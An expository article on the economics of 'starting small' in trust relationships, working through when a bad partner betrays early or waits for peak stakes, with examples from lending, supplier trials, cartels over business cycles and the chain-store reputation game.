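# Starting small: when gradually rising stakes expose a bad partner, and when he waits for the peak

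## What starting small is meant to do

A manager who has hired someone she knows little about will often give him minor assignments first and larger ones after each success. Lenders do the same with new borrowers, and buyers with new suppliers. Economists call this practice starting small. It is usually meant to protect against a partner whose intentions are hidden. If the new employee is going to shirk sooner or later, the manager would like him to do it on an assignment that hardly matters.

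Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, use this case to show a difficulty. Small assignments limit what the firm can lose, but the employee knows that larger ones will follow if he does well. If he means to shirk once, at the best moment, he has a reason to do well until then. The faster the manager raises his responsibilities, the stronger that reason becomes. She therefore has to trade off finding out early what he is like against having him on important work soon. She may also want to change the plan once she has learned something about him.

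### The trust game

Game theorists study the problem with a repeated game between a trusting party (the manager) and a partner (the employee). Each period, the trusting party sets the stakes, a, from 0 (no trust) to 1 (the most she could entrust to him). The partner sees her choice, then either honours the trust or betrays it.

| The partner | Trusting party gets | Partner gets | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
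| honours the trust | a | za | another period |
| betrays it | −ca | xa | the relationship ends |

All payoffs in a period scale with the stakes, a. For each unit of stakes, the trusting party gets 1 and her partner gets z if he honours her trust. If he betrays it, he gains x once and she loses c. Hua and Watson set z = 1, which is also the value used below. The partner knows his own x, but the trusting party knows only how likely each value is.

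Both sides discount, meaning they value later gains less than present ones. The discount factor d is what a gain of 1 in the next period is worth now. It can stand for impatience, the chance that the relationship will end for some outside reason, or both. With d = 0.9, a gain of 1 in every period starting now is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Some models use continuous time and a rate r instead, where d = e^(−r) for a period of length one, so d = 0.9 corresponds to an r of about 0.105.

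If the stakes stay constant, a partner who always honours trust collects za/(1 − d) in present value, while one who betrays at once collects xa. The stakes, a, cancel, so only x and z/(1 − d) matter. If x is larger, one betrayal is worth more to him than the whole future of the relationship, and he is a bad partner. Otherwise he is a good one. With z = 1 and d = 0.9, he is a bad partner if x is greater than 10.

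"Good" refers only to incentives here. A good partner with x = 5 would also betray if he expected the stakes to drop to zero next period, because he would then compare 5 with 1. Since a cancels, low stakes don't make a bad partner less inclined to betray and only reduce the loss his betrayal causes.

Suppose a bad partner has x = 12, and c = 10. If the trusting party keeps the stakes at 0.1 forever, he gets 1.2 from betrayal and only 1.0 from lasting good conduct. He therefore betrays her straight away, and she loses 1 instead of the 10 she would have lost at full stakes. But with a good partner, the same policy leaves her with a relationship worth 1 when it could have been worth 10.

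Suppose she treats the low stakes as probation, with one period at 0.1 and then full stakes for good. A bad partner can gain 1.2 by betraying her today. If he behaves instead, he earns 0.1 now and can betray her for 12 tomorrow, which is worth 10.8 to him today, for a total of 10.9. He therefore waits, and she loses the full 10 a period later. She learns nothing from the probation because good and bad partners both pass it. A bad partner gains by postponing betrayal if the stakes grow faster than a certain rate, which lies between constant stakes and an immediate jump to full stakes (the waiting condition). That rate depends on his x.

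Hua and Watson show how much the path of the stakes can matter. They compute several equilibria for the same population, where an equilibrium is a pattern of play in which neither side could do better by acting differently. The discount factor is about 0.905, which puts the line between good and bad partners at an x of about 10.5. About 38 per cent of partners are good, and the bad ones have values of x spread evenly between 11.5 and 30. Good partners honour trust throughout.

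- **Early exposure.** In one equilibrium every bad partner betrays in the first period, when the stakes are at their lowest. They rise so slowly afterwards that none of them would gain by holding out.
- **Defection at the peak.** In another, no bad partner betrays until the stakes reach their maximum in period 30, and then all of them do. For 29 periods their conduct is the same as that of the good partners.
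- **Betrayals spread over time.** In between lie equilibria in which bad partners drop out gradually as the stakes climb, those with the largest x first. A large x works like impatience: beside the sum he is putting off, the little he earns by behaving for another period counts for less.

The partners have the same motives in all three cases. The cases differ in their schedule, which is the path the stakes follow as long as a partner behaves well. As a result, a clean record is stronger evidence about a partner in some cases than in others.

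### Where the idea came from

*Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2018) begins its history of the subject with Thomas Schelling, who suggested in 1960 that people fund public goods in increments. If contributors split one large payment into many small ones, each risks little before finding out whether the others will pay too. Because the argument relies on limiting the loss at each step, it needs no theory of what kind of people the others are.

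*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) made doubt about motives central. One agent must decide whether to trust another whose motives she does not know, and he can show that he is reliable only through what he does. He therefore benefits from building a record of good service, and Sobel also describes when he benefits from exploiting the trust it has earned him. In Sobel's main model, an adviser informs someone who must act on the advice, and chance determines how much is at stake each period. In his loan model, as Hua and Watson describe it, a lender instead chooses the size of each loan, and a borrower, who may be a friend or an enemy, either invests the money or defaults. In equilibrium the loans grow gradually. The game set out above has the same form within each period, but it gives the good partner different payoffs and has no final period.

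Two 1996 papers found another use for low initial stakes, which applies when people can leave one partner for another. The definition of a good partner assumed that he has nothing further to gain after a betrayal, but this is often false in a large, anonymous market. A partner with x = 5 and d = 0.9 is good by that definition. But if he can find a new trusting party every period who knows nothing of his past and offers full stakes at once, he can collect 5 each period by cheating, compared with 1 by staying honest. The threat of ending the relationship then no longer restrains him.

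Ghosh and Ray (1996), in *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows*, and Kranton (1996), in *The Formation of Cooperative Relationships*, showed that cooperation can survive in such a setting if new relationships yield little at first, because anyone who cheats must then go through the slow start again. Suppose everyone starts with six periods of no trust and then goes to full stakes. The partner with x = 5 can still take his 5, but he then faces six empty periods before a stream worth 10 begins again. Because that stream is seven periods away, it is worth about 4.8 to him today. Cheating is therefore worth about 9.8 in total, slightly less than the 10 he gets by staying, so he stays. Five empty periods would not be enough, because the total would be 10.3. Looking back on their work, Ghosh and Ray (2023), in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, derive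 a very similar path, with one intermediate step before full stakes, as the quickest efficient route to full cooperation.

However, each pair has a reason to skip the slow start. The six empty periods gain the two partners nothing, and as long as everyone else starts slowly, the prospect of a slow start with someone new is enough to keep both of them honest. If every pair reasons this way, the custom collapses and so does cooperation. Kranton, who calls the early sacrifice a "bond", saw the same temptation and found that it disappears when new partners are uncertain enough about how much the other values the future. Ghosh and Ray reached a similar answer by adding a share of myopic people, who care only about the current period and always cheat. Each pair then has its own reason to be cautious, because either partner might be facing such a person. Oddly, the presence of people who always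 cheat makes cooperation possible for everyone else. Ghosh and Ray compare the pair's caution to the "testing loans" that Aleem (1990) found lenders making to new clients.

The myopic cheat is easy to expose, though. He betrays at any positive stakes, so a single modest test removes every cheat of this type, and the pair can then move to high stakes at once. But a bad partner with d = 0.9 passes that test, as the probation example showed. Whether a brief trial is enough therefore depends a good deal on which type one expects to meet, and the trial itself cannot establish which type to expect.

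Joel Watson studied how the stakes in a partnership change over time. In the summary of an early research project, Watson described inducing a party that would not benefit from long-term cooperation to cheat early, while little was at stake, and gave arms reductions and troop withdrawals as examples. Countries rarely strike one huge agreement, because cheating would be disastrous for the side that complied, so they proceed in phases. In *Starting small and renegotiation*, Watson (1999) models two partners, each unsure of the other, who jointly set the stakes over time, and examines which path survives if they can renegotiate the plan. In a companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment* (1999, published in a journal in 2002), Watson studies which paths serve the partners best and finds that good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at the start.

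Suppose the trusting party can choose only between full stakes and none, with d = 0.9 and c = 10. She gains 10 from a good partner and loses 10 to a bad one, so she needs at least a 50 per cent chance that he is good. If only 30 per cent of partners are good, she expects to lose 4 and declines, which shuts out good partners as well as bad ones. Hua and Watson confirm for the one-sided game that when intermediate stakes are allowed, some path of trust exists whatever the mix of partners, though it may have to start very low and take a long time.

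### Motives and ability

People start small to guard against incompetence as well as betrayal. A new employee may be willing to do the job but not able to.

*Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, working paper 1999, journal version 2003) studies firms in rich countries that look for suppliers in poorer ones. It draws on Egan and Mody's survey of American buyers, who often began with a small order for a simple product to learn whether the factory's manager and workers could meet their requirements. One buyer said, "I do not invest in plant X but in Mr. Y." In the model, the buyer can commit to a large project at once, run a trial first, or look for another supplier. If the buyer commits to the large project and the supplier turns out to be incapable of it, the buyer loses the investment.

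An invented example shows when a trial is worthwhile. Suppose the large project costs 60 and returns 100 if the supplier is capable, and nothing if he is not. A trial costs 2, takes one period and reveals whether he is capable. The discount factor d is 0.9, and no other supplier is available. If the chance that he is capable is one half, the buyer expects to lose 10 by committing at once, while a trial first is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 40 − 2 = 16. At 95 per cent, she should commit immediately, which is worth 35, compared with about 32 for the trial. At 5 per cent, even the trial loses money. Starting small is therefore best in a middle range of probabilities, and Rauch and Watson show that it becomes more attractive as the project grows riskier or other suppliers become harder to find.

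When a buyer doubts a supplier's ability, the advice is nearly the reverse of what the trust game suggests. She can go straight from a successful trial to the large order, because an incapable supplier cannot become capable by knowing that a large order is coming. She also learns more the closer the trial resembles the real project. When she doubts his motives, going straight to the large order gives a bad partner the chance he is waiting for, and he will do excellent work on the trial to get it.

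Rauch and Watson model uncertainty that both sides share, and they say explicitly that a partner with private knowledge of his own motives is a different problem. They set that problem aside in their basic model because, they say, buyers routinely monitor these suppliers, which leaves little room for opportunism. An extension of the model adds monitoring, which lowers the supplier's gain from slacking. In the trust game this reduces x, and if x falls below z/(1 − d), a partner who would otherwise be bad becomes a good one for as long as the monitoring lasts. A buyer who cannot monitor her supplier, and who sees a run of small orders filled on time, has learned that he can fill small orders. How much she has learned about his intentions depends on what he expected to come next.

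## Working out when a bad partner will betray

A bad partner intends to betray once and has to choose when. Each period he can ask whether behaving well for one more period would leave him better off. The answer depends on how fast he expects the stakes to rise.

### The waiting condition

Write a(k) for the stakes in period k. If the partner betrays in period k, he collects a(k)x and the relationship ends. If he honours the trust in period k and betrays in period k + 1, he collects a(k)z now and a(k+1)x a period later. The later sum is worth d × a(k+1)x today. He gains by waiting if

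a(k)z + d × a(k+1)x > a(k)x

Subtracting a(k)z from both sides and dividing by d × a(k)x gives the waiting condition:

a(k+1)/a(k) > (x − z)/(dx)

The left side is the growth of the stakes from one period to the next, and the right side depends only on the partner's own payoffs and his discount factor. The level of the stakes appears on neither side, so he treats a step from 0.01 to 0.02 exactly as he treats one from 0.5 to 1.

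Most of the examples below use x = 20, z = 1 and d = 0.9. With these values, a bad partner at full stakes gains 20 by betraying today. If he waits one period and the stakes don't change, he earns 1 from the extra period of good conduct and the later betrayal is worth 18 today, for a total of 19. He therefore waits if he expects the stakes to rise by more than 1/18, or about 5.6 per cent, because that would add more than 1 to the 18. Hua and Watson write the borderline case as an equation and use it to find the partner who is indifferent between betraying in one period and in the next.

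In continuous time, for each unit of stakes, he loses rx by delaying, gains z from good conduct, and gains gx from growth at rate g. He waits if gx + z is greater than rx, which means g is greater than r − z/x. With r = 0.105, this threshold is 5.5 per cent, which differs slightly from 5.6 per cent because of compounding.

The formula also separates good partners from bad ones. If x = z/(1 − d), the right-hand side of the waiting condition equals 1, so the partner needs no growth to go on behaving. A bad partner needs some growth, while a good partner can tolerate some decline.

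For the bad partners in Hua and Watson's example, the condition gives critical growth rates from 0.9 to 6.8 per cent a period. If the stakes rise steadily by less than 0.9 per cent, every bad partner betrays at the start. If they rise steadily by more than 6.8 per cent until they reach their maximum, every bad partner waits until then to betray. At rates in between, some betray at the start and others wait for the maximum.

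### What good conduct costs him

So far the partner has gained something by behaving well, like an employee who draws a salary while he waits for a better chance to steal. But behaving well can also bring him nothing (z = 0) or leave him worse off (z below 0), as when a spy has to hand over genuine secrets to keep his cover. The table gives the growth in stakes above which a partner waits, with d = 0.9.

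| | x = 12 | x = 20 | x = 30 | x = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good conduct pays him (z = 1) | 1.9% | 5.6% | 7.4% | 10.0% |
| It is neutral (z = 0) | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| It costs him (z = −1) | 20.4% | 16.7% | 14.8% | 12.2% |

A bad partner is more willing to wait the more he gains from behaving well in the meantime. For a partner with x = 20, the critical rate triples from 5.6 to 16.7 per cent if behaving well brings him a loss of 1 instead of a gain of 1. If the stakes grow by 8 per cent a period, he waits when behaving well brings him a gain, and betrays at once when it brings him a loss or makes no difference to him.

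The difference matters to a trusting party who wants to expose a bad partner early. Suppose she starts at stakes of 0.125 and wants to reach 1 without giving him a reason to delay betrayal. She needs 39 periods if he gains from good conduct, 20 if he neither gains nor loses, and 14 if he loses as much as he gained in the first case.

She can't make good conduct less rewarding for everyone, though, without turning some good partners into bad ones. The line between the two is at z/(1 − d), so it falls when z falls. At z = 1 the line is at 10, and a partner with x = 8 is good. At z = 0.5 the line is at 5, and the same man is bad. A test is most useful where the burden falls mainly on people who mean to betray, as it does with the spy, since a loyal agent loses nothing by handing over the other side's secrets.

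All these figures assume that the whole gain from betrayal rises and falls with the stakes, but many penalties don't. A thief may lose his licence or his good name whether he took a little or a lot. Suppose betrayal at any stakes also brings a fixed penalty of 1. Waiting becomes more attractive because it postpones the penalty. At stakes of 0.125, the partner with x = 20 and z = 1 gets 1.5 by betraying today (2.5 less the penalty), and growth of only 1.1 per cent is enough to make him wait. At full stakes he gains 20, so the penalty makes little difference and he needs growth of 5 per cent. A penalty above 2.5 would stop him from betraying at stakes of 0.125 but do little to stop him at full stakes. A fixed penalty therefore protects the trusting party while the stakes are small, but it also gives a bad partner less reason to reveal himself then.

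### One schedule, period by period

Suppose the stakes double each period until they reach the maximum and then stay there: 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 1, and so on. The partner has x = 20, z = 1 and d = 0.9. For each possible date of betrayal, the table shows the present value, at the start, of what he earns by behaving until then plus what he gets from the betrayal.

| He betrays in period | Stakes | Earned before | Gain from betrayal | Total |
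|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 8.1 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 14.6 | 15.3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 13.1 | 14.6 |

(The small discrepancy in period 4 is due to rounding.) He betrays in period 4, as soon as the stakes reach the top. Never betraying would be worth 8.0 to him, far less than betraying. Most of his gain comes from the betrayal itself, since the three periods of good conduct earn him less than 1. When the stakes double each period, it hardly matters whether he gains or loses from good conduct. With z = −1, betraying in period 4 is still his best plan and is worth 13.8.

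With 4 per cent growth, he instead betrays straight away. The stakes start at 0.125 and would rise to 0.13 in the next period. Betraying at once is worth 2.5 to him, while waiting one period is worth 0.125 + 0.9 × 0.13 × 20 = 2.465. The gap is small, but betraying at once beats waiting in every period, and the gap widens the longer he waits. When he betrays at the start, a trusting party with c = 10 loses 1.25.

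If a jump follows those two steps, so that the stakes run 0.125, 0.13, 1, waiting a single period is still worth slightly less than betraying today. But waiting two periods, until the stakes reach 1, earns him 0.242 from good conduct and 16.2 from betrayal, or 16.4 in all, so he waits. A trusting party who looked only at the next step would miss this and expect him to betray today.

The one-step condition therefore settles the matter only if growth does not speed up later. In general he compares today's betrayal with betrayal at every later date, and he waits if any of them is worth more:

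a(k)z + d × a(k+1)z + … + dⁿ × a(k+n)x > a(k)x for some n

Even a small jump can be enough to make the partner wait. In this example stakes of 0.14 in the third period would do it, since growth over the two periods together would then be slightly above two steps of 5.6 per cent. The jump can also be far off. If the trusting party holds the stakes at 0.125 for 25 periods and moves to full stakes in the 26th, the partner does better to wait through all 25. He stops waiting only when the probation reaches 26 periods. A long trial at constant small stakes would expose him at once if he expected it to last.

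A bad partner decides whether to wait based on how much he expects the stakes to rise, whatever the trusting party has planned. Because every payoff is proportional to the stakes, a risk-neutral partner treats an uncertain rise the same as a certain rise of the average size. If he thinks there is a 1 per cent chance each period that she will raise the stakes from 0.125 to 1, he expects growth of 7 per cent, and he waits. He stops waiting when he thinks that chance is below about 0.8 per cent. So even if she never intends to raise the stakes, he will not betray her unless he is nearly sure of that.

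### Why greedier partners betray earlier

In the first row of the table, the critical rate rises with x. A partner with x = 12 will wait for growth of 2 per cent a period, while one with x = 100 needs 10 per cent. The greediest partners therefore give up waiting first, as in Hua and Watson's example, because each partner loses a share of his prize by waiting, while the wage he earns in the meantime is the same for all. At full stakes and d = 0.9, a partner with x = 12 loses about 1.2 by waiting a period, and the wage of 1 nearly makes up for it. A partner with x = 100 loses 10, and the wage makes up only a tenth of that.

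Hua and Watson prove that this order holds for any path of stakes, however irregular. Their argument compares an early betrayal date with a late one. A partner who waits for the late date earns some sum S from good conduct in between, and S does not depend on his x. He also swaps the early prize for the late one, and the difference in their present values is x times a number that depends only on the path. If that number is positive, the late prize is worth more and everyone prefers the late date. If it is negative, each partner loses an amount proportional to his x by swapping, so the loss can exceed S for the greedy partner but not for the modest one, and never the reverse.

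When growth in the stakes slows down, each bad partner betrays once the next rise falls below his own rate, so those with higher rates betray earlier. Suppose the stakes rise by 10 per cent after the first period, then by 6.5, 4 and 1 per cent, and after that not at all. The partner with x = 30, whose rate is 7.4 per cent, waits through the first rise and betrays in period 2, because the next rise is only 6.5 per cent. The partner with x = 20 betrays in period 3 and the one with x = 12 in period 4.

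All this depends on good conduct being worth something to the partner. If z = 0, there is no wage, and every partner betrays when the discounted stakes are highest. If z is negative, the order is reversed, because every partner loses the same amount from a period of good conduct, and those who stand to gain most from a later betrayal are the most willing to accept that loss. On a path where growth slows from 25 per cent to 18, 15 and 10, with z = −1, the partner with x = 12 betrays in period 2, the one with x = 20 in period 3 and the one with x = 30 in period 4. A trusting party who has seen several partners betray therefore needs to know the sign of z to tell whether the greediest have gone, as they have if z is positive, or are still there, as they are if it is negative.

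Once the stakes grow by at least 1/d − 1 per period, which is 11.1 per cent when d = 0.9, every bad partner whose good conduct pays behaves well for as long as the growth continues, however large his x. The discounted stakes do not fall from one period to the next, so he loses nothing by delaying his betrayal and collects his wage in the meantime.

### Growth in place of good character

The waiting condition came from a comparison between two dates of betrayal. A partner might also consider never betraying at all. If the stakes rise by the same factor G every period and dG is less than 1, permanent good conduct starting from stakes a is worth

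za × (1 + dG + (dG)² + …) = za/(1 − dG)

This is at least the xa he could take now if G is at least (x − z)/(dx), the same critical value as before. So if growth never stopped, any rate that made him put off betrayal for one period would make him put it off forever.

The two conditions coincide because growth has the same effect as patience. A partner with d = 0.9 who faces growth of 5.6 per cent acts like one with a discount factor of 0.95 at constant stakes. At that discount factor, the line between good and bad partners is at 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, which is this partner's x. So in a quickly expanding business, someone who would cheat at constant stakes can be better off keeping his word, and his honesty is then not a pretence in the usual sense. The same applies to firms in a growing industry, including AI developers.

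But the stakes in the trust game cannot go above 1. At 6 per cent growth, they rise from 0.125 to 1 in 36 periods. A partner with x = 20 honours the trust throughout the climb, just as one with x = 5 does. He keeps honouring it even as the end approaches, because in every period until the last rise he still gains by waiting for the next one. Once the stakes stop rising, he no longer has a reason to behave well, though nothing about him has changed.

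### The peak

On the doubling schedule, the bad partner betrays in the first period at full stakes, and waiting one more period would lose him about 0.7. This is the simplest kind of peak, a plateau. Waiting is worthwhile for him only if the stakes will keep growing, so he has no reason to delay once they level off.

A pause in growth differs from a plateau if the bad partner expects the rise to resume. Suppose the stakes have stopped rising, but he believes they will later double and then stay constant. With x = 20, he will wait through a pause of up to ten periods. But a pause and a plateau look the same from the outside, so he may also mistake a pause for the top and betray before the trusting party has entrusted him with all she meant to.

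Falling stakes can also make good partners betray. The waiting condition still applies to them, but their critical growth rate is below zero. With z = 1 and d = 0.9, a partner with x = 5 honours the trust as long as the stakes shrink by no more than 11 per cent a period. For one with x = 8, the limit is 2.8 per cent. A single lasting cut can have the same effect, because the stakes just before it are large compared with those to come. The partner with x = 5 betrays just before the cut if he expects the stakes to drop by more than 56 per cent, and the one with x = 8 if he expects a drop of more than 22 per cent. After such a cut, both would be good partners again.

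Bad news about the relationship itself has a similar effect because it lowers d, the discount factor. At constant stakes, the partner with x = 5 stays honest only if d is at least 0.8. If he learns that from now on outside events have an additional 15 per cent chance of ending the relationship each period, his d falls from 0.9 to 0.765 and he betrays at once, even though the stakes haven't changed.

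### Cartels in booms and slumps

Economists have worked out the effect of a temporary peak most fully for cartels. Firms that agree to keep prices high are each tempted to undercut the rest. They can't enforce the agreement in court, so only the prospect of losing future profits if it collapses restrains them. The stakes are the profits currently available, which rise and fall with demand.

In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) find that the temptation to cheat is often greatest when demand is high. The working-paper version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), gives the derivation. All firms see the current demand before they set their prices. A firm that goes slightly below the agreed price takes the whole market, so with N firms it earns roughly N times its usual share for one period. After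 that, all the firms charge no more than their costs and never make a profit again. Demand in each period is independent of demand in the last, so this punishment is equally severe in good times and bad, while the gain from cheating grows with current demand.

An invented example with eight firms and d = 0.9 shows the effect. At the monopoly price each firm earns 60 in a slump and 140 in a boom, and the two are equally likely every period. A cheat gains an extra 7 × 60 = 420 in a slump and 7 × 140 = 980 in a boom. Either way he risks future profits worth 9 × 100 = 900, so the agreement holds in the slump and fails in the boom.

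The cartel can prevent this by lowering its price in booms. If each firm then earns 108 in a boom instead of 140, the gain from cheating drops to 756. The value of future profits also falls to 756, because later booms are less profitable too, so the agreement just holds. Prices fall while demand is high, even though no firm has cheated. In Rotemberg and Saloner's main model, firms never actually punish each other, and the "price wars" of the title are these planned price cuts. Similarly, a trusting party who controls the stakes could entrust less to a partner when the temptation to betray is unusually large.

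The assumption that a boom does not help predict the next period's demand is strong, since real booms usually last a while and then fade. Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, model demand as a cycle that firms can foresee. They agree that the gain from cheating is greatest in a boom. But they find that firms have the most difficulty colluding during recessions, because a firm that breaks the agreement when demand is falling gives up relatively little future profit. At the same level of demand, the cartel's price is lower when demand is falling than when it is rising.

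Suppose monopoly profits per firm repeatedly cycle through 60, 100, 140 and 100. At d = 0.9, a firm earning 100 on the way up has future profits worth about 920, compared with about 880 on the way down. The gain from cheating is the same at both points, so the agreement is weaker on the way down. When the cycle is long and smooth, the agreement is weakest a little after the peak. Demand has barely started to fall by then, so cheating pays nearly as well as at the peak, but more of the good years have passed.

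The danger thus comes in different phases in the two models, but in both a firm weighs present profit against the profits it expects later. *Collusion over the Business Cycle* covers both cases by letting demand switch at random between fast and slow growth. The most collusive prices the firms can sustain may be higher in booms if fast growth tends to continue, since the expected growth discourages cheating, and lower if fast growth tends to give way to slow growth. *Cyclical Markups* adds that more pessimistic expectations or a higher rate of return make colluding firms care less about future punishment, which in the trust game corresponds to a lower path of stakes and a lower d.

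The predictions also depend on whether a cheat can take the whole market. *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle* shows that if factories are small enough, the result for falling demand can reverse. Firms with little capacity still make some profit after the agreement breaks down, and more when demand is strong, so a price war punishes them less in good times. Knittel and Lepore (2006), in *Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels*, let firms choose how much capacity to build. If capacity is expensive enough, prices at a given level of demand are generally lower in the boom than in the recession. Haltiwanger and Harrington found the opposite pattern, which returns when capacity is cheap.

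It is less clear whether real cartels behave in these ways. Rotemberg and Saloner cite price wars among American railways in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s, which they place in periods of high demand. They also looked at cement, which the economist F. M. Scherer had singled out as an industry whose cartels kept breaking up in recessions, and found to their surprise that cement prices moved strongly against the business cycle. These cases fit the theory, but there are few of them, and prices can fall in a boom for other reasons.

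A broader study of American manufacturing, *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions. Prices did move against the business cycle more strongly in industries with high profit margins, as Rotemberg and Saloner would predict. But margins in concentrated industries were closer to what firms would earn without any agreement than to what a monopoly would earn. If many of these industries were not colluding much, their prices provide little evidence about when collusion breaks down. The cartel evidence gives some support to the idea that high present stakes strain an agreement, but it is not precise enough to test the waiting condition.

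### When both sides know the last period

A known ending is the most extreme kind of decline, since the stakes drop to zero after it. Suppose the good partner with x = 5 knows that the relationship will end after period 10, with full stakes until then. In period 10 he compares 5 from betraying with 1 from staying honest, and betrays. In period 9 he compares 5 from betraying now with 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 from betraying a period later, and waits. He also waits in every earlier period, so he is honest for nine periods before he betrays.

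A trusting party who knows all this would entrust nothing to him in period 10. But that makes period 9 in effect the last one, so he would betray her then. She foresees that too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so she should never trust him at all. Reinhard Selten found this unravelling in a story about a chain store that faces one possible competitor after another. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, show how a little doubt can stop it.

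In their version, a monopolist has shops in several towns, and in each town in turn a competitor decides whether to enter. If he enters, the monopolist can give in or start a price war. In one of their examples, a competitor who enters gains one half if the monopolist gives in and loses one half if it fights. An ordinary monopolist gets 0 by giving in and −1 by fighting, but more than 1 in any town the competitor stays out of. It would like to scare competitors off, but in the last town there are no later ones to scare, so it gives in. If the competitors have no doubt about its motives, then by Selten's argument it gives in everywhere.

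Kreps and Wilson now add a 10 per cent chance that the monopolist is tough and prefers to fight. An ordinary monopolist can pass for a tough one as long as it never gives in, and while many towns remain it would fight in every one. Competitors know this and stay out, so it doesn't have to fight. Once only four towns are left, an ordinary monopolist might give in if challenged, but the next competitor would still face a fight with probability 0.8, so he stays out too.

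With three towns to go, the entrant comes in. An ordinary monopolist now fights with a probability of only one third, and a tough one always fights, so the overall chance of a fight is 40 per cent. If the monopolist fights, the chance that it is tough rises from 10 to 25 per cent. The next entrant is then exactly indifferent between entering and staying out. If he enters and the monopolist fights again, the chance that it is tough rises to 50 per cent. In the last town an ordinary monopolist always gives in. Whenever a monopolist gives in, everyone knows it is ordinary, and all the remaining competitors enter.

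The number of towns still ahead determines when the reputation starts to weaken, so a monopolist with a thousand quiet towns in its past becomes unreliable with the same number left as one with ten. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the monopolist is tough keeps competitors out as long as more than ten towns remain. Kreps and Wilson also show that if encounters become more frequent and each matters proportionately less, the unreliable stretch shrinks towards the last moment, because it covers a fixed number of encounters and these now take less time.

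The monopolist has to be patient enough. If it discounts the future heavily, the ordinary type gives in at the first challenge and never builds a reputation. The same is true in the trust game. At constant full stakes, a partner with x = 20 gets 20 by betraying now and 19 by waiting a period, so he betrays in the first period however many are left. A partner with x = 5 would be a good partner if the relationship had no fixed end. Only a partner like that has reason to protect his reputation until shortly before the last period.

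How long before the end a bad partner becomes unreliable depends on how much the trusting party loses from a betrayal. Suppose that she can choose only full stakes or none, and that a few honest partners would honour her trust even in the last period. Let c be her loss from a betrayal divided by her gain from good conduct. In the last period, she will trust a partner only if the chance that he is honest is at least c/(1 + c). With n periods left, she will trust him if the share of honest partners among all partners is greater than (c/(1 + c))ⁿ. If c = 1, the fraction c/(1 + c) is one half, and a 10 per cent share of honest partners supports full trust while four or more periods remain, as in the chain-store game. If c = 10, the fraction is 10/11, and the same share supports full trust only while about 25 or more periods remain.

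## Choosing a schedule and keeping to it

A trusting party who can predict when a bad partner will betray her can plan the stakes around it. She has to decide how small to start, how fast to raise the stakes, and when she would like the betrayal to come, which isn't always as early as possible. The easiest case to start with is one where she announces a schedule and is bound by it, although few people are in that position.

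### Early or late

Suppose all bad partners have x = 20, with z = 1 and d = 0.9, so they wait if the stakes grow by more than 5.6 per cent a period. If she wants them to betray at the start, she can't raise the stakes faster than that, and she won't raise them more slowly because she also wants to reach full stakes with the good partners soon. If she wants them to wait for the peak, she has to raise the stakes at least that fast. Faster growth towards the same peak would mean lower stakes on the way up, so she chooses the same 5.6 per cent path. On this path a bad partner is indifferent between all dates of betrayal up to the peak, so a tiny change in the growth rate can determine whether he betrays at the start or waits for the peak.

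Now compare a betrayal in period k with one in period k + 1 on this path. The good partners behave the same in both cases. If the bad partner betrays in period k, she loses ca(k). If he waits, she gains a(k) from his good conduct and loses ca(k+1) a period later, which is d × ca(k+1) in today's terms. Because he is indifferent, d × a(k+1) equals a(k)(1 − z/x). One period's delay therefore changes her payoff by

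a(k) + ca(k) − ca(k)(1 − z/x) = a(k)(1 + cz/x)

The table gives this change per unit of stakes for a partner with x = 20.

| | c = 10 | c = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Good conduct pays him (z = 1) | +1.5 | +3 |
| It is neutral (z = 0) | +1 | +1 |
| It costs him (z = −1) | +0.5 | −1 |

If he gains from behaving well, delaying his betrayal always helps her, and it helps more the more she has to lose. She gets another period of useful work, and her loss from the betrayal shrinks in present value. The loss shrinks because his gain from behaving well is part of what keeps him waiting, so the stakes can grow more slowly than her discount rate. If behaving well leaves him worse off, the stakes have to grow faster than that rate to keep him waiting, so her loss gets larger in present value. When z = −1 and c is greater than x, the increase in her loss outweighs the value of the work he does in the meantime,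 and she would rather he betrayed her at once.

In the earlier example, a trusting party with c = 10 turned down full stakes because only 30 per cent of partners were good and she expected to lose 4. If the bad partners have x = 20 and z = 1, the best path she can commit to is worth about 4.0 to her. It starts at 0.40 and reaches full stakes in period 18, when all the bad partners betray. Even a bad partner is worth 3.0 to her, because he does good work for 17 periods before she loses 10, and that loss is only 1.7 when discounted to today.

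If bad partners betrayed in the first period of the same schedule, she would lose 4.0 to each, and the arrangement would be worth −0.9. Starting lower would not make it worthwhile. A bad partner betrays at the start only if that is worth at least as much to him as honouring the trust forever. With z = 1, lasting good conduct is worth the same to him as to her. So if betraying at the start is his best choice, a good partner can be worth at most 20 times the starting stakes to her, while she loses 10 times the starting stakes to a bad one. With 30 per cent good partners, her expected gain is at most 6 times the starting stakes and her expected loss is 7 times, whether she starts at 0.4 or at 0.004. A smaller start reduces the loss, but the long climb that has to follow reduces the gain in the same proportion.

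Early exposure is more likely when a bad partner loses something by behaving well, because the stakes can then rise much faster without giving him a reason to wait. In the unpublished draft *Screening for Mr. Good Bob*, Kreps (2018) works out this case for z = −1 and a trusting party who can commit. He finds that she wants a bad partner to betray early if c is greater than x and late if c is smaller, in line with the formula above. With several kinds of bad partner, the best path has a separate stretch for each kind, during which the stakes grow at exactly that kind's critical rate.

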